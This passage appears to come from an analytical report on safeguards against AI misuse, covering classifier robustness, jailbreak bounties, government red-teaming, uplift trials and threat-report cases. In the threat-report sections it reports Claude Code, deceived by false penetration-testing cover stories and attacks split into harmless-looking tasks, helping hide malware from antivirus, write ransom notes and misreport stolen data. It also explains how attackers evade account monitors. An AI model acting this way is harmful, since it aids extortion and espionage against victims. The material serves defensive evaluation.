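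The classifiers that guarded Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 were another version, smaller and less strict, that covered biology rather than chemistry. Anthropic also warned that it might be easier to get answers to a real attacker's questions than to those in its contests, and that jailbreakers would adapt once such classifiers became common.

Its tests before release addressed some of these doubts. The new classifiers blocked 98.3% of attacks saved from the earlier bounty programme, compared with 93.1% for the old classifiers, so the share that got through fell by about three-quarters. They also blocked 99.7% of 10,000 prompts made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions. But the bounty attacks came from people trying to beat the older system, and nobody had adapted them to the new one.

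Anthropic also measured coverage, which is how much of the relevant subject the classifiers recognise. The classifiers blocked every question from an internal trial about planning a biological attack, 72.3% of the questions in a public virology test and 64.6% of those in a broader public test of weapons-related knowledge. Both public tests leave out the most hazardous questions, so the lower figures are not necessarily failures. The results also suggest that the classifiers would often block a virologist with legitimate questions of the same kind.

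Human testers still found several jailbreaks before release. Most of these badly degraded the model's answers, and Anthropic said it had an effective fix for each. Anthropic moved its bounty programme to Opus 4 on the day of release. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* includes testing the company's monitoring among its aims, so a successful attack can also show whether offline monitoring would have caught it.

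Anthropic's case for its safeguards depends heavily on such repairs. It expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten, or up to 73 days a year. If so, an attacker who needed help for months would repeatedly lose access, but one who needed it for only a few days might not.

The best evidence that Anthropic can repair flaws quickly is its rapid response test, which used about 16,000 prompts from the invited programme and cut the attack success rate from 11% to 0.53%. As in real use, the classifier was trained only on attacks that came before those it was tested on. But the people who wrote the later attacks had not seen the new classifier, whereas a determined attacker would notice that an old method had stopped working and try something else. Anthropic expected that some attacks would get around this kind of repair entirely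 and require a new design.

### The 2026 successor

Within a year, Anthropic had replaced its separate checks on requests and answers with a classifier that reads each answer together with the request, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes. To save money, Anthropic now screens all traffic with a very cheap check on the model's internal activity and sends only about 5.5% of it to a more expensive classifier.

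The exercise tested four safeguard designs by offering red-teamers bounties for getting answers to eight weapons questions. An attack counted as a "high-risk" flaw if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail the unguarded model gave, and as a universal jailbreak if it did so for all eight.

| Design | Attack attempts | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) |
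|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The top row shows that the doubts about the 2025 results were justified. Nobody in the invited programme found a universal jailbreak in the strict prototype, but once Anthropic tuned the same basic design to refuse very little, red-teamers found four, after 27 hours each on average.

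There is convincing evidence that the safeguard has become much less burdensome to run. The production version refused about one request in 2,000 during a month-long trial on real traffic, and it used a small fraction of the previous generation's computing power. This gives a company much less reason to weaken it or switch it off.

The gain in robustness is less certain. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one high-risk flaw, after 30 hours. At the previous system's rate, the same number of attempts would have found between three and four. But if the two systems were equally robust and flaws were independent, red-teamers would still have had roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The two systems also guarded different models, and the bounties and questions changed between tests.

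Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. A zero in the table therefore does not mean that no universal jailbreak existed. Bounties attract a wide range of people, but the most capable testers may be working elsewhere.

### What government testers found

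Those testers include government bodies. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers before and after release. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave them unprotected and partly protected models, design details, a record of known flaws and live classifier scores. The testers found several universal jailbreaks. One exposed a weakness so basic that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of fixing only that flaw.

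OpenAI gave AISI similar access from May 2025, while preparing ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. AISI attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again, with the two teams meeting about once a week. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), this produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers, and others exposed gaps in the product's setup that let harmful material through unchecked.

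AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but developing one took sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the test, and argued that on the real service those warnings would probably have got an attacker banned before finishing a jailbreak.

This argument has two weak points. First, a banned attacker can open another account, and OpenAI has not shown how reliably it would recognise the same person. Second, OpenAI repaired the flaws as testers found them, so readers are left unsure how much work it would take to find the next flaw. It would have helped to publish how long the testers needed in each round, because a steep rise would suggest that few flaws were left to find.

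CAISI examined a different risk, that an outsider could take over someone else's AI agent. In July 2025 it found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent that, in some circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI first thought the flaws were harmless, then developed an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. That speed is encouraging, but this was a conventional software fix, whereas some of the biological safeguards needed new training.

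AISI has published its broadest results without naming the systems it tested. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the expert effort needed to break the safeguards rose from ten minutes on one system to more than seven hours on another, and presented this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. The number is accurate, but a comparison of two systems doesn't establish a trend, and AISI found that basic, widely known jailbreaks still worked on other recent systems.

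AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Under these attacks, the systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards. Protection was usually much weaker outside biology, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. One reason for the uneven protection is that a company may build an extra monitor for only one subject. Another is that a subject with few harmless uses is easier to block.

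More capable models were not reliably safer. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition, and found an R² of 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. The competition tested AI agents on many kinds of malicious request, so the result is weak evidence about biological safeguards specifically, but it is evidence against the idea that models will become secure simply by becoming more capable. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, attributes the gains in robustness to engineering effort in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

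### Results from 2026

By spring 2026, OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards against cyberattacks, and AISI tested those on GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request in the test, including multi-step agentic tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI had supplied the requests. After the test, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

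AISI can report such a problem but cannot order a company to fix it. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that the institute has no regulatory power and keeps much of its research private. The article also reports that AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Claude and Gemini.

Red-teaming is also becoming more automated. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced a technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once software does most of the searching, the number of attempts, their cost and the warnings they set off are more useful measures of robustness than the hours an expert spends.

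FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, now publishes a cost estimate. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and assembled them into 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. In July 2026 they tried these on four leading models, using requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological, and explosive weapons. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these five domains.

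| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert-guided combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

More than three-quarters of the expert-guided combinations worked on Grok 4.5. Its safeguards had improved in biology, where the experts found no universal jailbreaks, compared with ten for Grok 4.3. In the other four domains, they found about as many as for Grok 4.3, or more. AISI had described the same unevenness in 2025 without naming the companies.

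The zeros for Claude and GPT are easier to misread, because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, including AISI's automated technique. They describe their test as a minimum standard. GPT-5.5 also scored zero, although AISI had broken its cyber safeguards in only six hours. A good result on the leaderboard therefore means that cheap, public methods are unlikely to work, which is still enough to stop many would-be attackers.

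### From expert hours to real attackers

It is hard to tell from the hours in these studies how well the safeguards would protect against actual criminals. Most red-teamers never succeeded, so the average time among those who did is too low for the whole group. In Anthropic's public challenge, the 50-hour average covers four people, while the other 335 who passed the first question gave up or ran out of time. The participants were also unusually interested in jailbreaking. AISI expects novices to take far longer than its own experts, but nobody has measured how much longer.

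On the other hand, once one person finds a jailbreak and posts it online, others can use it without having to search for their own. A safeguard that takes each attacker 50 hours to break would deter many of them, but not if the first attacker's method lets the rest break it in a few minutes. Its protection then depends on how soon someone finds and shares a working method, and how quickly the company notices and fixes the problem. In the public challenge, participants found a jailbreak within a week.

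A shared jailbreak is not always easy for others to use. Participants who had answered seven of the eight questions still needed at least three hours of active work on the last one, with a grader telling them whether they had succeeded. A novice using someone else's method would have no grader and might not recognise a wrong answer. Anthropic also watches for shared jailbreaks, so a method is more likely to keep working if only a small group knows it, though it then helps fewer people.

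A jailbreak can also make a model comply but take away much of the ability that made it dangerous, so the attacker gains little. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. In a small trial that Anthropic ran in 2025, novices with an expert's jailbreak were no better at planning how to obtain a virus than novices with only the internet.

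AISI, by contrast, found that its jailbreaks preserved nearly all of a model's accuracy. Both results can be true because some attacks degrade a model's answers much more than others, and AISI deliberately looked for attacks that did little damage. The contest winners also had no reason to improve an answer once it passed. Anthropic's evidence therefore supports the claim that many jailbreaks produce poor answers, but not that a skilled attacker would have to accept poor answers.

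A safeguard that takes an expert six or seven hours to break is a weaker defence against cyberattacks than against biological weapons, because many people who would want to misuse a model for hacking already have technical skills, and some do this kind of work for a living.

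## Trials with human participants: how much dangerous help the models give

Making jailbreaks harder to find reduces harm only if the answers the safeguard blocks would have helped an attacker (link 5). Benchmarks can't show whether they would, because they test what a model knows, not what a person can do with it. Trials with human participants, called uplift trials, test this more directly.

### How an uplift trial works

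The design of these trials comes from medicine. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker they worry about, usually novices, and randomly assign them to use either a model plus the internet or the internet alone, so that the groups are alike on average in everything except access to the model. Both groups get the same task, which has to stand in for making a weapon without being dangerous, so participants either write a plan that nobody carries out or do laboratory work with harmless materials. The markers should not know who had a model, because a marker who expects it to help may score its users more generously. In good trials, researchers also choose the main outcome in advance, so that nobody can later pick whichever measure shows the largest effect.

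The result is often an odds ratio, such as the 4.7 that AISI found for writing a feasible virus protocol. Suppose that 20 of 100 people succeed with the internet alone. Their odds of success are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, which would mean about 54 successes in 100 with the model, or 2.7 times as many. AISI's interval for the ratio, from 2.8 to 7.9, would put the number between 41 and 66. If only one person in 100 succeeded with the internet alone, the same ratio would mean four or five successes with the model. The threat depends on how many people succeed, so assessing it requires the success rate without the model as well as the ratio.

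### Plans and computer tasks

Most trials assess only work done on paper or a computer. AISI has gone further than most by trying out some model-written protocols in a laboratory to check the scores it gave them. It scores protocols on a ten-point scale, where anything below five lacks an essential component.

Anthropic's small planning trial for Claude Opus 4 compared average scores rather than the number of successful plans. Using the model raised the average score 2.53-fold, but all the plans would still have failed.

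*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a broader study, also found a large effect. It gave novices eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, and those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, though the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. The result rests on many answers from rather few people. Ten people without science backgrounds answered all the written questions, alternately with and without a model, and another 47 with programming experience did the computer tasks.

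In this study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Companies had released most of the models before introducing heightened protections.

The largest trial, run by Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights, found that the model gave much less help. It involved 527 non-experts, about 140 of them in biology (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). One group planned an attack with an unreleased model, another used the internet alone, and a third planned with the internet and revised the plan with the model the next day. Four to six experts marked each plan without knowing whether the model had been used.

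The model produced what Gupta and colleagues call material uplift for radiological weapons but not for biological ones. To count as material, the improvement on at least one measure had to be statistically significant and cover at least a tenth of the scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising a plan. A model that helped only the people starting from scratch would fail this strict test, so "no material uplift" does not mean no help. Still, the experts' estimates give little reason for alarm about the biological plans. By the lower of the two expert panels' averages, a plan made with the model had a 7% chance of delivering a weapon and a 2.6% chance of causing the intended casualties.

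In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with doctorates, but no weapons background, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus. None of them succeeded. Markers checked for 18 mistakes, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. The twelve people using Claude Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for ten people using Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for ten using the older Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 group made fewer mistakes than the Opus 4.6 group perhaps because its members could spread their hours over four days instead of three. In groups this small, such details or chance can outweigh a real difference between models.

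Some trials are too weak to support much of a conclusion. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test that gave twenty novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of a pandemic virus. Ten used the company's new open-weight model, Beam, and ten used a rival open model, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, and one person earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The zeros are mildly reassuring, but the test had no internet-only group to measure uplift against. Beam also refuses dangerous biology requests more often than most open models, so some of its users' low scores may be due to refusals, which an attacker could remove.

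### Work in a real laboratory

Even a good plan can fail in the laboratory. AISI reports that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This doesn't establish how many would have succeeded without the model. More determined people may also have both asked more questions and worked harder, which could explain some of the link between use and success.

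*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein, using either a reasoning model or the internet alone. The paper argues that lack of skill, more than lack of knowledge, is often the main barrier for untrained people. Pilots like this one have had ten participants or fewer, so they can show how to run such a trial but are too small to measure the uplift.

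The best evidence comes from a trial by Active Site, an American research organisation. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the trial, which ran for eight weeks from June 2025 and involved 153 people with little laboratory experience. Participants worked alone, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received goals but no instructions, and chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. One group of 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked.

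The trial's blinding was unusually thorough. Two couriers with no part in the assessment collected the samples, which staff tested in batches containing samples from both groups. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies that made the models, helped fund the trial. It had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without. The difference fell just short of statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial and estimated that a model made success on a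 typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

The main result is less informative than the number of participants suggests, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual completion rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

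The trial can still rule out a very large effect. If models had multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.7, as AISI found for writing protocols, about 25% of the people using them would have completed the core tasks, or 19 people rather than the four who did. The upper end of the trial's interval corresponds to a completion rate of about 17%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly describes the result as grounds for some confidence that the effect was not large.

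### Why paper and laboratory results diverge

The evidence that tacit skill explains these results is mixed. People learn this kind of skill by watching and practising, for example how to keep a sample sterile or judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation. But models appeared to help most with growing cells, which depends heavily on tacit skill. They helped less with assembling DNA, where participants needed exact sequences and the right materials. The models often got these wrong, and novices could not tell.

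Errors may therefore explain as much of the gap as poor manual skill does. A wrong detail that might lose a few marks in a written plan can stop a laboratory experiment. Scoring also differs, since written tests usually give credit for partial answers, but Active Site's main outcome gave no credit for completing only two of the three core tasks.

How people use the models also matters. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often beat novices who were using the same models, so the novices got less from the models than they could have. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a photograph for advice. Using a model more did not predict success at growing cells, perhaps because asking more questions doesn't help someone who can't recognise a bad answer. This result conflicts with AISI's observation about heavier users.

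Both studies used models from about the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models does not explain why the results disagree. It matters more for whether either result still holds. According to AISI, it was in mid-2025, about when the Active Site trial began, that models first outperformed experts at solving laboratory problems from photographs.

### How much help survives a jailbreak

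All these trials measure how much a model can help, usually with its safeguards reduced or switched off. To measure what a safeguard achieves, researchers also need a group of participants who have to get past it. Anthropic ran a trial with such a group in spring 2025 and published preliminary results in an appendix to its safeguards report.

The 24 participants had backgrounds in science or engineering but no experience in biology. They had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for obtaining an infectious virus, and people with extensive biosecurity experience marked the plans against a rubric. Anthropic divided the participants into three groups of eight.

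| Group | What participants could use | Time allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Internet search | Two days | Baseline |
| Unrestricted | A model without safeguards | Two days | Significantly better than both other groups |
| Jailbreak | A model with safeguards, and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak | Three days | No significant difference from the control group |

The third group received a ready-made jailbreak, as if someone had posted it online. Finding one can take an expert many hours, but having it gave the group no measurable advantage. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak had made the model much less capable. If so, a safeguard can still reduce harm after someone has bypassed it.

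This trial comes closer than any other to measuring what a safeguard prevents, but it is small. With eight people in each group, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one and a half times the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores). The jailbreak could therefore have preserved a fair amount of the model's help without the test detecting it. Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned people at random or whether the markers knew who had used which tool.

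The jailbreak group also got an extra, third day because its members had trouble at first with the model and the tool. The added time should have helped them, which makes their poor result more striking. But their trouble suggests that an awkward tool may have held them back more than a weakened model did. Anthropic checked that they could get answers about virology and helped anyone who reported errors, but it did not separate the two causes. This matters because a criminal could build a better tool but would still get worse answers if the jailbreak itself damages them.

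The trial's main limitation is that it tested only one jailbreak. Anthropic itself warns against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade a model's performance as much, and AISI has found some that leave accuracy nearly intact. Repeating the trial with one of these jailbreaks and groups several times larger would be more informative than measuring again how many hours experts need to find a jailbreak.

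Amazon's trial offers a little supporting evidence from a different safeguard. After finding uplift for radiological weapons, the company trained the model not to give the kinds of help that had caused it and updated the model's content filter. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded their thresholds when they repeated the test. They do not describe the repeat test in detail or say that its participants tried to jailbreak the model.

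### Were the thresholds set too early?

The case that companies acted too soon is stronger than it was in 2025. Participants in the Active Site trial could use rival models and Claude Opus 4 without its classifiers, only a month after Anthropic had activated ASL-3 for Opus 4. They still completed the core tasks no more often than people with a search engine. They also had a fully equipped laboratory, a stock of materials and weeks of paid time, all of which a real attacker would have to arrange. On this evidence, the classifiers on Opus 4 mostly blocked help that would not have got a novice through the laboratory work, and they also blocked some legitimate science.

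But Anthropic had to decide in May 2025, before Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. It was better to risk too much caution than too little, because nobody can undo an epidemic, whereas a company can remove an unnecessary classifier within days.

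The participants also worked under restrictions that an attacker could ignore. For example, they could not study the tasks outside their sessions and had only four hours of training in how to use a model. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that models may help users with basic university training in biology more than novices, because trained users ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the models' effect in the cell-growing task. However, they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of practice in the main techniques, so they could not test the idea properly.

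Newer models may also depend less on the user's skill. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that increasingly carry out biological design work instead of explaining how to do it. In Anthropic's protocol trial, Mythos Preview working alone made an average of 4.0 critical mistakes, about the same as biologists who used it. If a model does as well without a person, a novice's poor questions no longer limit the quality of the plan, although someone still has to do the laboratory work.

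Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) reports a more worrying result from a defensive task. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using models, had 16 hours to devise ways of protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the three pairs with a generalist biologist outperformed all three pairs with a specialist. The sample was very small, and every pair had Mythos 5, so the exercise did not measure how much the model helped. The result still suggests that the model can make up for missing specialist knowledge in planning. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan a biological attack, and all five plans had critical gaps.

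These results justify keeping safeguards on current models. But any trial will be out of date by the time researchers publish it, so a company that dismisses reassuring results as too old could never discover that a safeguard is unnecessary. Running laboratory trials more often, with current models and people who have some training, would address this problem. Reflection says it is in the early stages of such trials for more capable models, and Anthropic is supporting longer studies of how laboratory skill affects the risk.

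## Observation of real use: misuse detected on deployed models

Most of the public evidence on how real offenders, rather than volunteers in trials, use AI models comes from the companies' threat reports. In 2025 these reports dealt mainly with hacking, fraud and propaganda. Biological research, where companies first applied heightened safeguards, did not feature prominently until 2026.

### How companies look for misuse

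Account monitoring combines software with human investigators. Unlike a classifier guard, it is meant to identify the person or group behind many exchanges, which may be spread across several accounts.

Automated flags are often the first sign of misuse. Anthropic uses classifiers for cyberattacks and YARA rules, which are patterns that security analysts write to recognise malicious code. Some checks work before a user sends a prompt. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes four accounts that North Korean hackers opened in October 2024 using internet addresses and domains already linked to them. Anthropic's systems banned two of the accounts immediately, and the hackers abandoned the other two without sending a prompt.

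Anthropic has a tool called Clio for finding misuse that no rule anticipates. It summarises conversations and groups similar ones, so analysts can notice a suspicious pattern without first reading individual chats. Analysts also search the records for signs of an operation when there has been no alert, which is known as "threat hunting". Other leads come from journalists, researchers and rival companies.

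After confirming a case, investigators look for connected accounts, ban them and write new detection rules. They may also warn victims, inform the authorities and give other companies indicators of compromise (traces, such as internet addresses and file names, that help defenders recognise the same attacker).

The table lists seven cases that Anthropic disclosed in its 2025 reports, in testimony to Congress, and in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026.

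| Operation | What alerted Anthropic | How long it had been active |
|---|---|---|
| North Korean malware accounts | Automatic check of new accounts | Stopped before the first prompt |
| Espionage with Claude Code | Automated flag, then a human investigation | Up to two weeks after the first confirmed attack |
| Data extortion with Claude Code | Threat hunting | About a month or more |
| Attacks on Vietnamese infrastructure | Threat hunting | Up to nine months |
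| Russian-speaking malware developer | Clio | Not stated |
| Pro-Russian radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | Tip from outside investigators | Not stated |
| Grant application for research on enhancing a virus | Biological classifier | Not stated |

Investigators found two of the most damaging operations on this list through threat hunting, which means the alerts in place at the time had missed them, in one case possibly for months.

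### Why one monitor is not enough

Serious misuse is rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company handles 10 million conversations, of which 10 are seriously harmful. Its monitor catches 9 of the 10 but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 10,000 harmless conversations, so only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each flag would need more than 800 hours.

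Suppose a second monitor checks only the flagged conversations. If it has the same error rates as the first monitor and its mistakes are independent of the first's, it will keep about 8 of the 9 harmful conversations and about 10 of the 10,000 harmless ones. The reviewer then has about 18 conversations to read, which takes an hour and a half, and nearly half of them are harmful. But the two monitors together miss about 2 of the 10 harmful conversations, so no human reviews those.

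Real monitors do worse than this because their mistakes are not independent. If the first monitor flags a lecturer's question about malware, the second probably will too. If the second stage kept 10% of the false alarms instead of 0.1%, the reviewer would have about 1,000 harmless conversations to read.

Monitoring whole accounts helps detect attackers whose projects span many conversations. A monitor that flagged only one in ten of an attacker's conversations would have a 99.5% chance of flagging at least one of 50. But innocent people who use a model heavily are also more likely to be flagged at least once. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, someone who has 1,000 harmless conversations has a 63% chance of at least one wrong flag. Banning users after a single flag would therefore exclude many of the company's best customers.

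Attackers can also spread their work over many accounts so that no single account looks suspicious, and some misuse can't be detected from conversations alone. In April 2026 Anthropic discovered a Chinese app studio that was using Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks these personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those for an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic found that the deception was not visible in any exchange. A more accurate conversation monitor would not have solved this, because the harm came from what the studio told its customers elsewhere.

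### The threat reports of 2025

Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025. The August report, which has the widest range of cases, describes a Chinese group that used Claude for nine months against Vietnamese telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural systems. It also describes North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep jobs at Western technology companies under false identities. About 80% of the workers' use looked like the daily work of someone already employed, so a monitor looking for harmful content would have been unlikely to flag it. Anthropic found many of the workers' accounts through public reporting and information from partners.

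Samples of the Russian-speaking developer's malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public service for checking suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating the code. A review of stored conversations that took a day would have been too late to stop the malware's release, though it could still end the developer's access.

In 2025, Google found malware that calls a language model while running, to write new malicious functions or disguise its own code. Until recently, state-backed groups had used AI mostly for common tasks such as research and troubleshooting. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president for security, described the change at a congressional hearing in December 2025 and called the development "still nascent" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

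OpenAI had been warning since early 2025 about a different abuse, illicit distillation, in which a rival secretly collects a model's answers in bulk to train its own. This is a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because the copy can acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

### The data-extortion operation

In the main case in Anthropic's August report, a criminal used Claude Code, the company's tool for writing and running programs, to steal data and blackmail the data's owners. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

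The criminal wrote Claude Code a file of standing instructions, which listed preferred methods of attack and falsely claimed that the user was testing networks under official support contracts. Claude Code then scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, helped break into networks and collected passwords. It disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools and, when antivirus software still detected them, suggested other ways to hide them.

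Claude copied medical records, bank details and other files, then analysed each victim's finances to work out how much to demand. It also wrote the ransom notes. Ransomware gangs usually encrypt victims' files, but this criminal threatened to publish them instead. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

In its account of the Vietnamese case, Anthropic mentions in passing that it found both that case and this operation through "ad hoc threat hunting". It later dated the findings to June 2025. The company banned the accounts, began developing a classifier for this kind of activity and a second detection method, and shared technical indicators with partners.

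Anthropic does not give the dates of the first break-in or the bans, or say whether any victim paid. Readers can conclude that monitoring ended this criminal's access to those accounts, but they cannot tell how much of the damage came first. Most of the damage probably did, since 17 organisations may have been affected.

### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a more automated operation. In mid-September the company detected a group using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

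Human operators chose the targets. Their software divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences, a cover story much like the extortionist's.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People made perhaps four to six decisions in each attack, such as approving the move from scanning a network to breaking into it. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results, which slowed the group down.

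Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that an automated system raised an alarm within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, and human investigators then took over. Asked why it had taken so long, Graham said that the group had hidden where its traffic came from, split the work into harmless-looking parts and deceived the model. It had also spread the work over many accounts. LaCasse reports in *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* that Graham believed the activity would have triggered a flag earlier if the users' location in China had been visible.

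Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Some accounts may therefore have remained active for more than three weeks after the first attack. Anthropic also found signs that the group had handed its access to some victims' systems to other teams. Those organisations benefited more from being notified than from the bans, because closing a Claude account does not remove an intruder from a victim's network.

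Outside specialists disputed parts of this account. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the security researcher Daniel Card, who called it "a marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, who doubted that attackers could get models to do what nobody else can. The security expert Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. The Stack reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the case that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that experts also disagreed about how autonomous the operation had been.

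Beaumont's complaint is the strongest, because Anthropic shared indicators only privately with partners, including other AI companies, so most defenders could not search their own networks for the group. Outsiders also could not check the attribution to China, which rests on the network the group used, its choice of targets and its working hours, with breaks for lunch and Chinese public holidays.

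The estimate of 80% to 90% is also Anthropic's own, based on the volume and timing of requests. Anthropic's shorter post of the same title (2025) at first wrongly said that the attack made thousands of requests per second. The company corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

The doubts about novelty matter less, because Graham himself told Congress that the campaign used known techniques. Most of these objections concern how autonomous and new the attack was, but monitoring would have been just as useful if people had done half the work of the attack.

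### What happened after the bans

The 2026 report addresses some of the criticism, since Anthropic published indicators of compromise for many of its cases. The report also contains much better evidence about what offenders do after a ban.

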